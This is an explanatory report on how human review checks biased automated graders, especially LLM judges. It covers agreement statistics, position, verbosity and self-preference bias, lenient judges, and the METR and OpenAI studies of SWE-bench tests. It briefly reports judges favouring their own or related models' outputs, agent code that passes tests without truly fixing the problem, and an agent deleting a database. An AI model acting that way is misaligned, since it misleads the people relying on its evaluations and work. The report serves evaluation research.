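# Human review as a safeguard against biased automated evaluation

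## What is automated evaluation, and what is human review supposed to add?

In automated evaluation, a program scores work such as school essays, code or, increasingly, the output of AI systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on AI testing. In human review, people read some of the outputs, usually a small share, to check the program. How much protection this gives depends on what kind of mistakes the program makes and which outputs people read.

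In this report, an automated grader is any program that scores outputs without a person. An item is one output that needs a score, such as an answer, an essay or a code change.

### Three kinds of automated grader

The usual automated grader for code is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the submitted code and check what it does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password empty. An AI agent, a language model that can act through tools such as a file editor, submits a fix. One test tries to log in with an empty password and another with no password value, and the fix passes these tests only if the page refuses both. The item being graded is the code change, and its score is pass or fail.

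An essay can't be checked by running tests, so school testing programmes have used trained scoring engines. Typically the developers take a large set of essays that people have already scored, measure features of each one (length, vocabulary, spelling and so on), and fit a statistical model that predicts the human score from those features. A pupil then writes 400 words on whether schools should ban phones, and the engine returns a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. That 4 is a prediction of the score a human would have given, so the engine can reproduce whatever habits the original scorers had. It can also rely on a feature like length, which was associated with good writing in the training essays but doesn't make writing good.

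The newest kind is the LLM judge, a large language model that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs. In another example from Anthropic's guide, a customer-support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer, and the judge receives the chat and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The judge gives separate verdicts on whether the agent showed empathy, whether it explained the resolution clearly, and whether it based its answer on the refund policy it had looked up. Developers can change the criteria by editing the prompt, without a new set of human-scored examples, which is a large part of the appeal for open-ended work where many different answers could be good.

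Evaluators also automate because of volume and cost. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges over five weeks. At one minute per judgment, a person would need roughly 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The judges in that study cost between $0.15 and $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word). If each judgment takes 1,000 tokens of input, which is a guess, one model could read the whole set for about $80 to $2,700. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many questions with slightly less reliable automated grading over fewer questions that people grade by hand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of a drawback beyond errors in the scores, which is that a decision to automate can lead evaluators to measure whatever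 a machine scores easily.

### Random error and per-item bias

Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, in the sense that a panel of careful experts would settle on a 6. Two LLM judges each score it ten times, with these invented results:

| Judge | Ten scores for the same answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 5, 7, 6, 8, 4, 6, 7, 5, 6, 5 | 5.9 |
| Biased | 8, 8, 8, 7, 8, 8, 9, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 |

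The noisy judge is typically off by about a point, and a single score could easily be a 4 or an 8. But its errors fall on both sides of the right score, so its average is within 0.1 of it. The biased judge gives extra credit to long answers like this one. Its scores barely vary, but they average 8, which is two points too high, and another thousand tries would not correct the error.

In symbols, each score is

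$$\text{score} = q + b + e$$

where $q$ is the quality of the item, $b$ is the per-item bias and $e$ is random error, drawn afresh each time. Averaging $n$ scores divides the typical size of the random error by $\sqrt{n}$ and leaves $b$ exactly where it was. Per-item bias, then, is the error in an item's score that recurs when the grader scores the item again, because the grader responds to something other than quality.

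A grader can have a large $b$ and no $e$. Anthropic describes an automated check that marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Rerunning it gives the same wrong mark every time. Repeatability is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and anyone who checked only for consistency would think the biased judge in the table was the better one. Norman and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that always prefers the first of two answers. Its verdicts would be perfectly repeatable but would not depend on quality.

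Averaging over more items doesn't reliably remove a judge's bias. If a judge favours long answers and one AI system writes long answers, that system's average stays inflated however many questions it answers. Adding judges helps up to a point. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, treat each judge as having its own constant leniency or strictness relative to a panel, and show how rotating the judges cancels those differences. They acknowledge that bias shared by the whole panel remains. Majority votes have the same limitation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the number of judges on a jury matters less than how far their errors coincide. If five judges all overrate length, their majority vote will too.

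Detecting a bias that every available grader shares requires a reference from outside the graders. In practice, that reference is a human label, which is a score or verdict that a person gives to the item being graded.

### Comparing a grader with people

The simplest comparison is exact agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same score. In a made-up example, an LLM judge and a person each mark the same 200 refund chats pass or fail. The judge's error rates come from an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), where the judge wrongly fails 10% of good outputs and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones.

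| | Person: pass | Person: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Judge: fail | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

They agree on 135 + 35 = 170 chats, so exact agreement is 85%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that passed every chat unread would agree with the person on 150 of them, or 75%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

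$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two graders kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts independently of each other. The judge and the person each pass 75% of chats, so by chance both would pass a chat 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. Adding these gives a $p_e$ of 0.625. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The program that passes everything has a kappa of 0 because its $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.75.

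Percent agreement and kappa differ just as clearly in real data. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges preferred the same response on 22 of 29 questions, which gives 76% agreement but a kappa of 0.51.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all items get the same verdict. Suppose the support agent improves until people pass 190 of 200 chats, and the judge passes 192, including 186 of those 190. Exact agreement rises to 95%, but kappa drops to 0.42 because two graders with these pass rates would agree 91% of the time by chance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because most items in its validation sets share one verdict by design. It reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients instead.

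Agreement and kappa can also differ because they count different items. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs that people have compared, Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48. If people preferred each answer half the time, correcting for chance would lower 85% only to 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, but kappa probably includes them. If so, ties explain much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.48.

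Neither measure shows where the errors fall. The pass rate doesn't either, because it is an aggregate metric, one number computed over many items. In the table of 200 chats, the judge and the person each pass 150, so the judge's pass rate is correct even though 30 of its verdicts are wrong. The 15 wrong passes and 15 wrong fails cancel out. Suppose the wrongly passed chats were all long and apologetic, and the wrongly failed ones all curt and correct. Agreement, kappa and pass rate would be the same if the 30 errors were scattered at random. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to look at slices, which are subsets of items that share a feature such as length, topic or language.

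### Four jobs that share one name

"Human review" can mean at least four jobs, and each needs a different sample of items. Suppose the judge above has scored all 10,000 of a company's refund chats, and the company can have people read 200 of them.

It could use them to look for faults that nobody has thought of. Random sampling is a poor way to do this, since most chats are ordinary, and a fault that affects one chat in a thousand would be missing from most random samples of 200. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest deliberately reading cases with extreme scores, cases that barely passed or failed, tasks whose score varied between attempts, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. A reader might notice, for example, that the judge credits the agent with following policy whenever a reply quotes a policy number, even an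 invented one. A single clear case proves that the fault exists. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make the same point about safety checks, where a handful of confirmed incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, may be all that the reviewer needs. This kind of reading cannot show how common a fault is, because the reader chose cases that seemed likely to contain one. Dubois and colleagues state explicitly that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

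Estimating the overall error requires the opposite approach, a random audit, in which every chat has the same chance of selection. If the person disagrees with the judge on 30 of the 200, then about 15% of all the verdicts are probably wrong, or some 1,500 chats, give or take 500. Even a small random sample can be more informative than thousands of automated scores. In a synthetic example from *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024), 5,000 automated labels give a precise but wrong estimate of 70% acceptable answers, when the truth is 73.3%, while 100 human labels give a much wider range, 65% to 82%, that contains the truth. The company can also use the estimate of the judge's error rates to correct its average. But the audit corrects only the 30 wrong verdicts it found and leaves nearly 1,500 others unidentified.

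A customer or pupil whose score is wrong is helped only if that score is corrected. Routing does this by sending selected items to people, whose scores replace the automated ones. It should select items where the automated score is most likely to be wrong or where a mistake would do the most harm. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, flags low-confidence judgments, contested judgments and severe failures for people to inspect when needed. If 200 flagged chats contained 90 errors, routing would correct three times as many verdicts as the random audit did. But the 45% error rate among flagged chats would not be an estimate of the judge's overall error rate. And if the flags depend on the judge's own confidence, its confident errors may never reach a person.

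Discovery, auditing and routing all rely on the assumption that the human reviewer is right. Setting the standard means deciding what counts as right, such as whether a polite refusal that follows the refund policy should pass. Experts in the field write the rubric, then several of them score the same items independently and look at where they differ. Anthropic's proposed test of a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Here the 200 readings might cover just 50 chats with four readers each. Those chats should span the full range of quality and include plenty of borderline cases, because disagreement doesn't show up on easy ones.

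Experts can disagree a lot. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan operations, four experts split two against two on 26 of 190 items, and their agreement was 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The LLM judge agreed with the individual experts about as well as they agreed with one another, at an average kappa of 0.40. When experts agree this little, a disagreement between the judge and a person may result from the judge's error, the person's error or a question the rubric didn't settle.

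The audit also needs different chats from the ones people used to set the standard. If developers adjust the judge's prompt until it matches the experts on those 50 chats, its agreement with the experts there will overstate how well it does on the other 9,950.

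## How biased are automated graders now?

Recent measurements of per-item bias mostly concern LLM judges. The largest set comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. The judges date from April 2024 to March 2026. The study covers three public benchmarks, each containing pairs of answers to the same question. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chat answers that people have compared, JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

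Norman and colleagues ran all the judges at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output instead of sampling at random. They also switched off or restricted the newer models' built-in reasoning, so judges that reason more before giving a verdict might show different biases.

### Agreement depends on the benchmark

Norman and colleagues subtracted each judge's kappa from its exact agreement with the reference. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 had 84.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.489, a gap of 35.9 points.

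| Benchmark | Exact agreement, 21 judges | Kappa, 21 judges | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

The gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench runs from 33.8 to 41.3 points. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, but human ties, which the agreement figure leaves out, probably account for much of it. On RewardBench, which has no ties, chance explains nearly all of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 agrees with the reference on 94.3% of pairs, which with a 50% chance baseline gives a kappa of 0.886, close to the reported 0.879. The MT-Bench gap is therefore not a good measure of how much raw agreement overstates judges' reliability in general.

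Judges that agree equally well with people's chat preferences can differ widely in how well they recognize correct answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with those preferences (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge picks the correct answer, their kappas are 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. Llama 3.3 70B has the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the 20th-highest on JudgeBench, where it picks the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that chose its judge by agreement with chat preferences could easily end up with one that often picks the wrong answer.

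### Position bias

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, Norman and colleagues presented each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Every answer then comes first exactly once, so a judge that ignored the order would give first place half of the wins. The bias is the distance from one half:

$$\text{position bias} = \left|P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5\right|$$

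Across the 21 judges, it ranges from 0.002 to 0.192. The highest value is for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Norman and colleagues also report a flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate on MT-Bench is 18.9%.

These two numbers are not quite consistent. If 19% of pairs flip, all in favour of the same position, and there are no ties, that position wins 59.5% of the verdicts, for a bias of 0.095. Ties might account for the rest of the published value, or that value might be the difference between an answer's win rates in the two orders, which is twice as large. The flip rate is easier to interpret, because it means that the order of the answers decides nearly one in five of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts.

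The same judge is almost perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues reran the pairs three to five times in the same order and computed Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and can handle more than two sets of verdicts. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 but had a position bias of 0.125. Near-identical reruns are expected at temperature 0, whatever the verdicts are based on. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who reports repeatability above 0.95 also show that position bias is below 0.10.

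A grader with a very low average position bias can still change its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. Kimi K2.5 has a bias of only 0.004 but flips on 9.5% of MT-Bench pairs, presumably because its flips towards the first answer and towards the second nearly cancel out. A developer who has it judge a pair in only one order therefore has about a one in ten chance of getting a verdict that the opposite order would have changed.

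Harder questions make most judges more sensitive to order. The average flip rate rises from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rises from 12.7% to 38.0%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall to about 2%. GPT-4o-mini is among the cheapest of the 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.6 is the most expensive, so large evaluations, where price matters most, may well use the judges most sensitive to order.

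Unlike most biases, position bias is one that evaluators can detect without human labels. They can run every pair in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie, which doubles the number of comparisons. Human effort is better spent on biases that this method can't detect.

### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is the tendency to give answers extra credit for length. Concern about it goes back to the first studies of LLM judges. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues described LLM judges' preferences for longer answers, for answers in certain positions, and for their own outputs.

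Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias from the difference in length between the two answers in a pair. On MT-Bench, 17 of the 21 judges had values below 0.005, and the highest value was GPT-4o-mini's, at 0.010. Norman and colleagues describe these values as an order of magnitude smaller than the effects in 2023-era studies, and conclude that evaluators using standard pairwise prompts no longer need to prioritize checking for verbosity bias.

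A decline seems likely, but these figures don't show that it was tenfold. The older figures, which Norman and colleagues take from a later paper, are contributions to the variance of scores, a different quantity from the new measurement. The new measurement also covers only English text, one prompt template and comparisons between two answers. A judge that scores a single essay from 1 to 10 could respond to length differently. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) is less reassuring about bias in general. It tests judges on both original and deliberately altered answers and finds that attributes unrelated to quality influence the preferences of most of them, including strong ones.

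### Do judges favour their own outputs?

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs by more than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers 70% of the time might be biased, or its answers might be better.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by using questions with checkable answers in maths, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The informative pairs are those in which exactly one answer is correct.

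On the maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to another model's, it was right 96.6% of the time, so most of its self-preference was legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on the maths problems and 73% of the time on the factual questions.

The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B has the right answer in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and the wrong one in 40. If it chooses its own answer in all of the 960 and in 34 of the 40, it is right in 960 of the 994 cases where it chose itself, or 96.6%. It has also rejected the correct answer in 85% of the cases where its own was wrong.

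Does that 86% show a preference for its own work? Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of it doesn't. A model that got a maths problem wrong will often fail to recognise the correct solution too, and may pick the wrong one no matter which model wrote it. They therefore replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, keep the correct alternative, and ask again:

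$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{vote for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{vote for another's wrong answer})$$

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B votes for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time. The difference of about 20 points is self-preference. The 54.1% may be so far below Chen and colleagues' 86% because Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's vote probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues count final verdicts. Llama-3.2-3B votes for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time and for other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so it shows no self-preference.

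Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 queries in total. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and the measured bias fell by 89.6% on average. The conference version of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* instead describes the 89.6% as a share of reported instances, but the results for individual judges are consistent with an average reduction.

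A finding that lost significance may still be real, because the samples are often tiny. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 20 wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B kept a self-preference of 9.4 points on 29 wrong answers and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Self-preference remained significant for only 2 of 11 judges on maths, compared with 7 of 11 on factual questions, where Llama 3.3 70B kept a self-preference of 23 points. The larger models, which evaluators would most like to use as judges, tend to keep more of their self-preference.

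Findings also conflict on the remedy. Chen and colleagues found that letting the judge reason before its verdict substantially reduced the preference for its own wrong answers. Using the new baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent improvement, and Qwen models showed a stronger preference for their own answers.

Most of the judges in both papers date from 2024. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for self-preference in rubric-based grading. In this kind of grading, the judge sees one output and decides whether it meets each of several yes-or-no criteria. A program can check some of these criteria, such as "contains no commas".

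The self-preference measure is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes criteria that its own outputs fail, divided by the same rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge shows no self-preference, even if it is equally lenient to all models.

On programming problems, where the criteria were 5,685 tests that the submitted code had to pass, 8 of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although its verdicts were 97% accurate. A judge can have both a high ratio and high accuracy if it rarely passes code that fails. For example, wrongly passing 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would give a ratio of 20 but barely reduce its overall accuracy. The ratio shouldn't be read as a measure of favouritism alone, because the objection from Roytburg and colleagues also applies here: code that GPT-5 got wrong probably fails for reasons that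 GPT-5 has trouble detecting. Still, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for task difficulty and judge quality. On simple instruction-following criteria, the ratios were much closer to 1, and only two were significantly above 1.

They also tested medical chat answers against criteria that call for more judgement. GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. The largest distortion among all the judges was 10 points, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. Both Llama judges, however, were stricter with their own answers than with other models'. The reference was a majority vote of five LLM judges, not human labels, so the test would not detect any bias the five share.

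A judge from a different company can still be biased towards the model it grades, according to *Preference Leakage* (2025). Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one. The existing model, or a relative of it, then tends to favour the new model when used as a judge. The paper distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: they may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. It describes this bias as harder to detect than those identified earlier. The new model can carry a different company's name, and outsiders may not know what it was trained on.

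### Judges that approve wrong answers

A judge can also be too lenient with everyone. To study this, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues at the National University of Singapore (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models write comments explaining the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for programming exercises. All 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. A comment might be invalid because it suggests an incorrect fix or refers to a line of code that isn't in the program. Human experts labelled all the comments from six of the models, and labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours.

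Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments, but they caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Suppose a share $g$ of outputs is correct. The judge passes most of these, plus the incorrect outputs it fails to catch, so the pass rate it reports is

$$\text{reported pass rate} = g \times 0.96 + (1 - g) \times (1 - 0.25)$$

if its rates are exactly 96% and 25%. When 80% of outputs are correct, this gives 0.768 + 0.150, or 91.8%. When only 50% are correct, it gives 0.480 + 0.375, or 85.5%.

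| Outputs that are correct | Judge with 96% and 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.8% and 53.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91.8% | 76.3% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 65.2% |

When real quality falls by 30 points, the reported pass rate falls by about 6. Since 96% is a lower limit and 25% an upper limit, the typical judge in the study would report even higher pass rates than these. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but also rejected 16% of the valid ones, so it understates quality when most outputs are good and overstates it when half are bad. The calculation assumes that a judge's two rates stay the same for every model it grades, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.

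The judges' overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. With that mix, a judge that correctly identifies 96% of valid comments and 25% of invalid ones agrees with people on 90.7% of all comments. A program that approved every comment unread would agree with them on 92.5%.

Chance-corrected coefficients don't clearly show the judge's weakness either. Its kappa is 0.24, but with so few invalid comments, a good judge could have a low kappa too. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports PABAK, among other alternatives, instead of kappa. PABAK fixes chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no verdict. This judge's PABAK is 2 × 0.907 − 1, or 0.81, which would reassure most readers. The weakness is unmistakable only when the report gives separate rates for correct and incorrect outputs.

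Adding judges helped, but most invalid comments still went undetected. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of them. Rejecting a comment whenever four judges objected raised this to 30.9%. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught those. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary by the university group behind the study, describes the typical judge as rubber-stamping.

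This evidence covers one task, and the judges are no newer than mid-2025. The best 2026 judges score highly on JudgeBench, which suggests that current models may be better at catching errors. But JudgeBench tests whether a judge can choose the better of two answers, which is easier than noticing that a single answer is wrong, so those scores don't show that the leniency has gone.

### Which biases have shrunk?

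Verbosity bias has probably shrunk in pairwise comparisons, but less is known about other formats. Position bias depends more on which model is the judge than on when it was released. The best judges of early 2026 have flip rates of only 2–4%, but GPT-5.4's rate on MT-Bench is 11.4%, higher than the older GPT-4.1's 7.8%. Self-preference is smaller than researchers first reported, but in some strong judges it is still large enough to change a ranking. Nobody seems to have repeated the Singapore study with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the leniency it found persists.

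A single agreement figure can't show which of these biases a judge has. Suppose systems A and B each produce 500 outputs, and people pass 400 from each. Three invented judges each make 100 mistakes:

| The judge's mistakes | Exact agreement | Kappa | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong passes and 50 wrong fails, spread evenly | 90% | 0.69 | 80% | 80% |
| 50 wrong passes for each system | 90% | 0.62 | 90% | 90% |
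| 100 wrong passes, all for A | 90% | 0.62 | 100% | 80% |

The lenient judge in the middle row overstates both systems by 10 points but correctly shows them as equal. The judge in the bottom row, which might belong to the same family as A, shows a false 20-point lead. Both judges have the same kappa. Correlation with human scores would miss a different error, because a judge that scored everything two points higher than people do would still correlate perfectly with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compares 54 judges, also concludes that correlation alone isn't enough to validate a judge. To tell the lenient judge from the self-preferring one, evaluators need the judge's error rate on each system's bad outputs, which requires human labels on a reasonable number of bad outputs from both systems.

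## What does a person find by reading a small number of outputs?

Someone who reads 60 randomly chosen outputs will very probably meet a fault that affects one item in twenty, and will very probably miss a fault that affects one in a thousand. Suppose a fault affects a share $p$ of all items. Each item the reader draws is free of it with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ of them are free of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of meeting the fault at least once is therefore

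$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| How common the fault is | 20 items | 60 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 6% | 18% |

For a 95% chance of meeting the one-in-a-thousand fault, the reader would need about 3,000 items.

These are the odds for one particular fault, and a grader can have many. Suppose it has 50 unrelated faults that each affect one item in a thousand. Together they affect about 5% of items, so someone who reads 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, and will typically find about three and miss the other 47. When there are many rare faults, a small sample is therefore likely to reveal some of them, but finding a few doesn't mean the list is complete.

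A reader who finds nothing can still put a limit on how common a fault might be. The usual limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 60 random refund chats contain no invented policy numbers, up to 5% of the company's 10,000 chats, or 500, could still contain them. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

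Both formulas assume that the reader recognises the fault whenever it appears. A reader who notices it only half the time has a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of finding a one-in-twenty fault in 60 items, and the upper limit on the fault's rate after a clean sample doubles to 10%. Readers can improve their chances by starting with items that look suspicious. They can also learn a lot from ordinary items if the fault is common, as it was in AI-written code.

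### Code that passed its tests

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of test results with the judgments of the people who would have to approve the code. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI agent gets a description and the project's code from before the fix. The agent then writes a code change, which is graded by tests the agent can't see.

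METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They read 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The per-model counts add up to 265 changes that had passed the tests, and the other 31 are presumably the failed changes that maintainers read as a check on the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written the changes. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they would in normal work.

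The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection in this study can reflect the reviewer's standards as well as a flaw in the change. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which sets human-written changes at 100%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply an average automated score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

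The size of the gap is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 changes, that figure could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. The gap would be about 16 points if the true value were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, which are already in their projects. That would have raised the 68% and exaggerated the gap.

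Maintainers could give one of three main reasons for each rejection: the change didn't correctly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 had fewer test failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more changes whose only problem was poor quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

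Strictness about style doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also asked how close each change was to something the maintainer could accept, and tried counting any change that was at least 80% of the way there as a success. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

METR cautions that the study doesn't show that the models are incapable of acceptable work, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. Better prompts might remove many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, on old problems from one benchmark, and METR had asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes,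 so the difference could reflect either the project's tests or the reviewer.

A smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Research Update*, had already found the same kinds of fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two other open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of the model's changes and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

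None of the four passing changes was ready to use, but four is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The exact version of the rule of three, which matters for such a small sample, gives an upper limit of 53% for the share of passing changes that were ready to use. The later study's unadjusted figures imply that maintainers accepted about 39% of passing changes, which is well below that limit, although its reviewers were more lenient about missing tests. The larger study was needed to estimate how often the problems occurred, though a few hours of reading had been enough to find them.

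The newest model in the maintainer study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes more recent evidence from a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. The usual check on a patch is whether the program still crashes. The newest Claude model stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' own tests for the fix only about 61% of the time. One AI-style patch for the programming language PHP raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash but also broke legitimate uses. A second set of tests caught the fault, but only because people who knew what the code should do had written them.

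### Tests that rejected correct solutions

METR's maintainers judged code that agents had written. OpenAI had engineers judge the problems and their tests instead, and they found errors in the other direction. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

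In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem calls for a tool to read type hints in Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that names the function anything else fails. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the problem description didn't mention. For example, the tests for a mathematical function in the SymPy library cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one. The remaining seven had miscellaneous faults.

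OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. A problem that rejects correct solutions is much more likely to end up in that group than a sound one. If none of the other 362 problems had flaws, the rate for the benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16%. The true rate is probably higher, but the audit can't show by how much.

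Choosing problems that o3 failed also limited the kinds of fault the engineers could find. Tests that reject correct work make a problem look hard, so the audit includes it. If the tests accept incorrect work instead, the problem looks easy, and o3 may pass it every time without anyone reading the result. METR's maintainers found so many wrong passes because they read changes that had passed.

OpenAI's findings cast some doubt on METR's calculation, which assumes that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption with the 31 failed changes and found a wrongly rejected one on only 1 of the 27 problems they covered. But it hadn't chosen those changes at random. If the tests wrongly reject changes more often than METR found, its gap is somewhat too large.

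OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed sound. At least 82 of those 500 were flawed. Reviewers in 2026 had a better idea of where to look, because they could focus on problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed.

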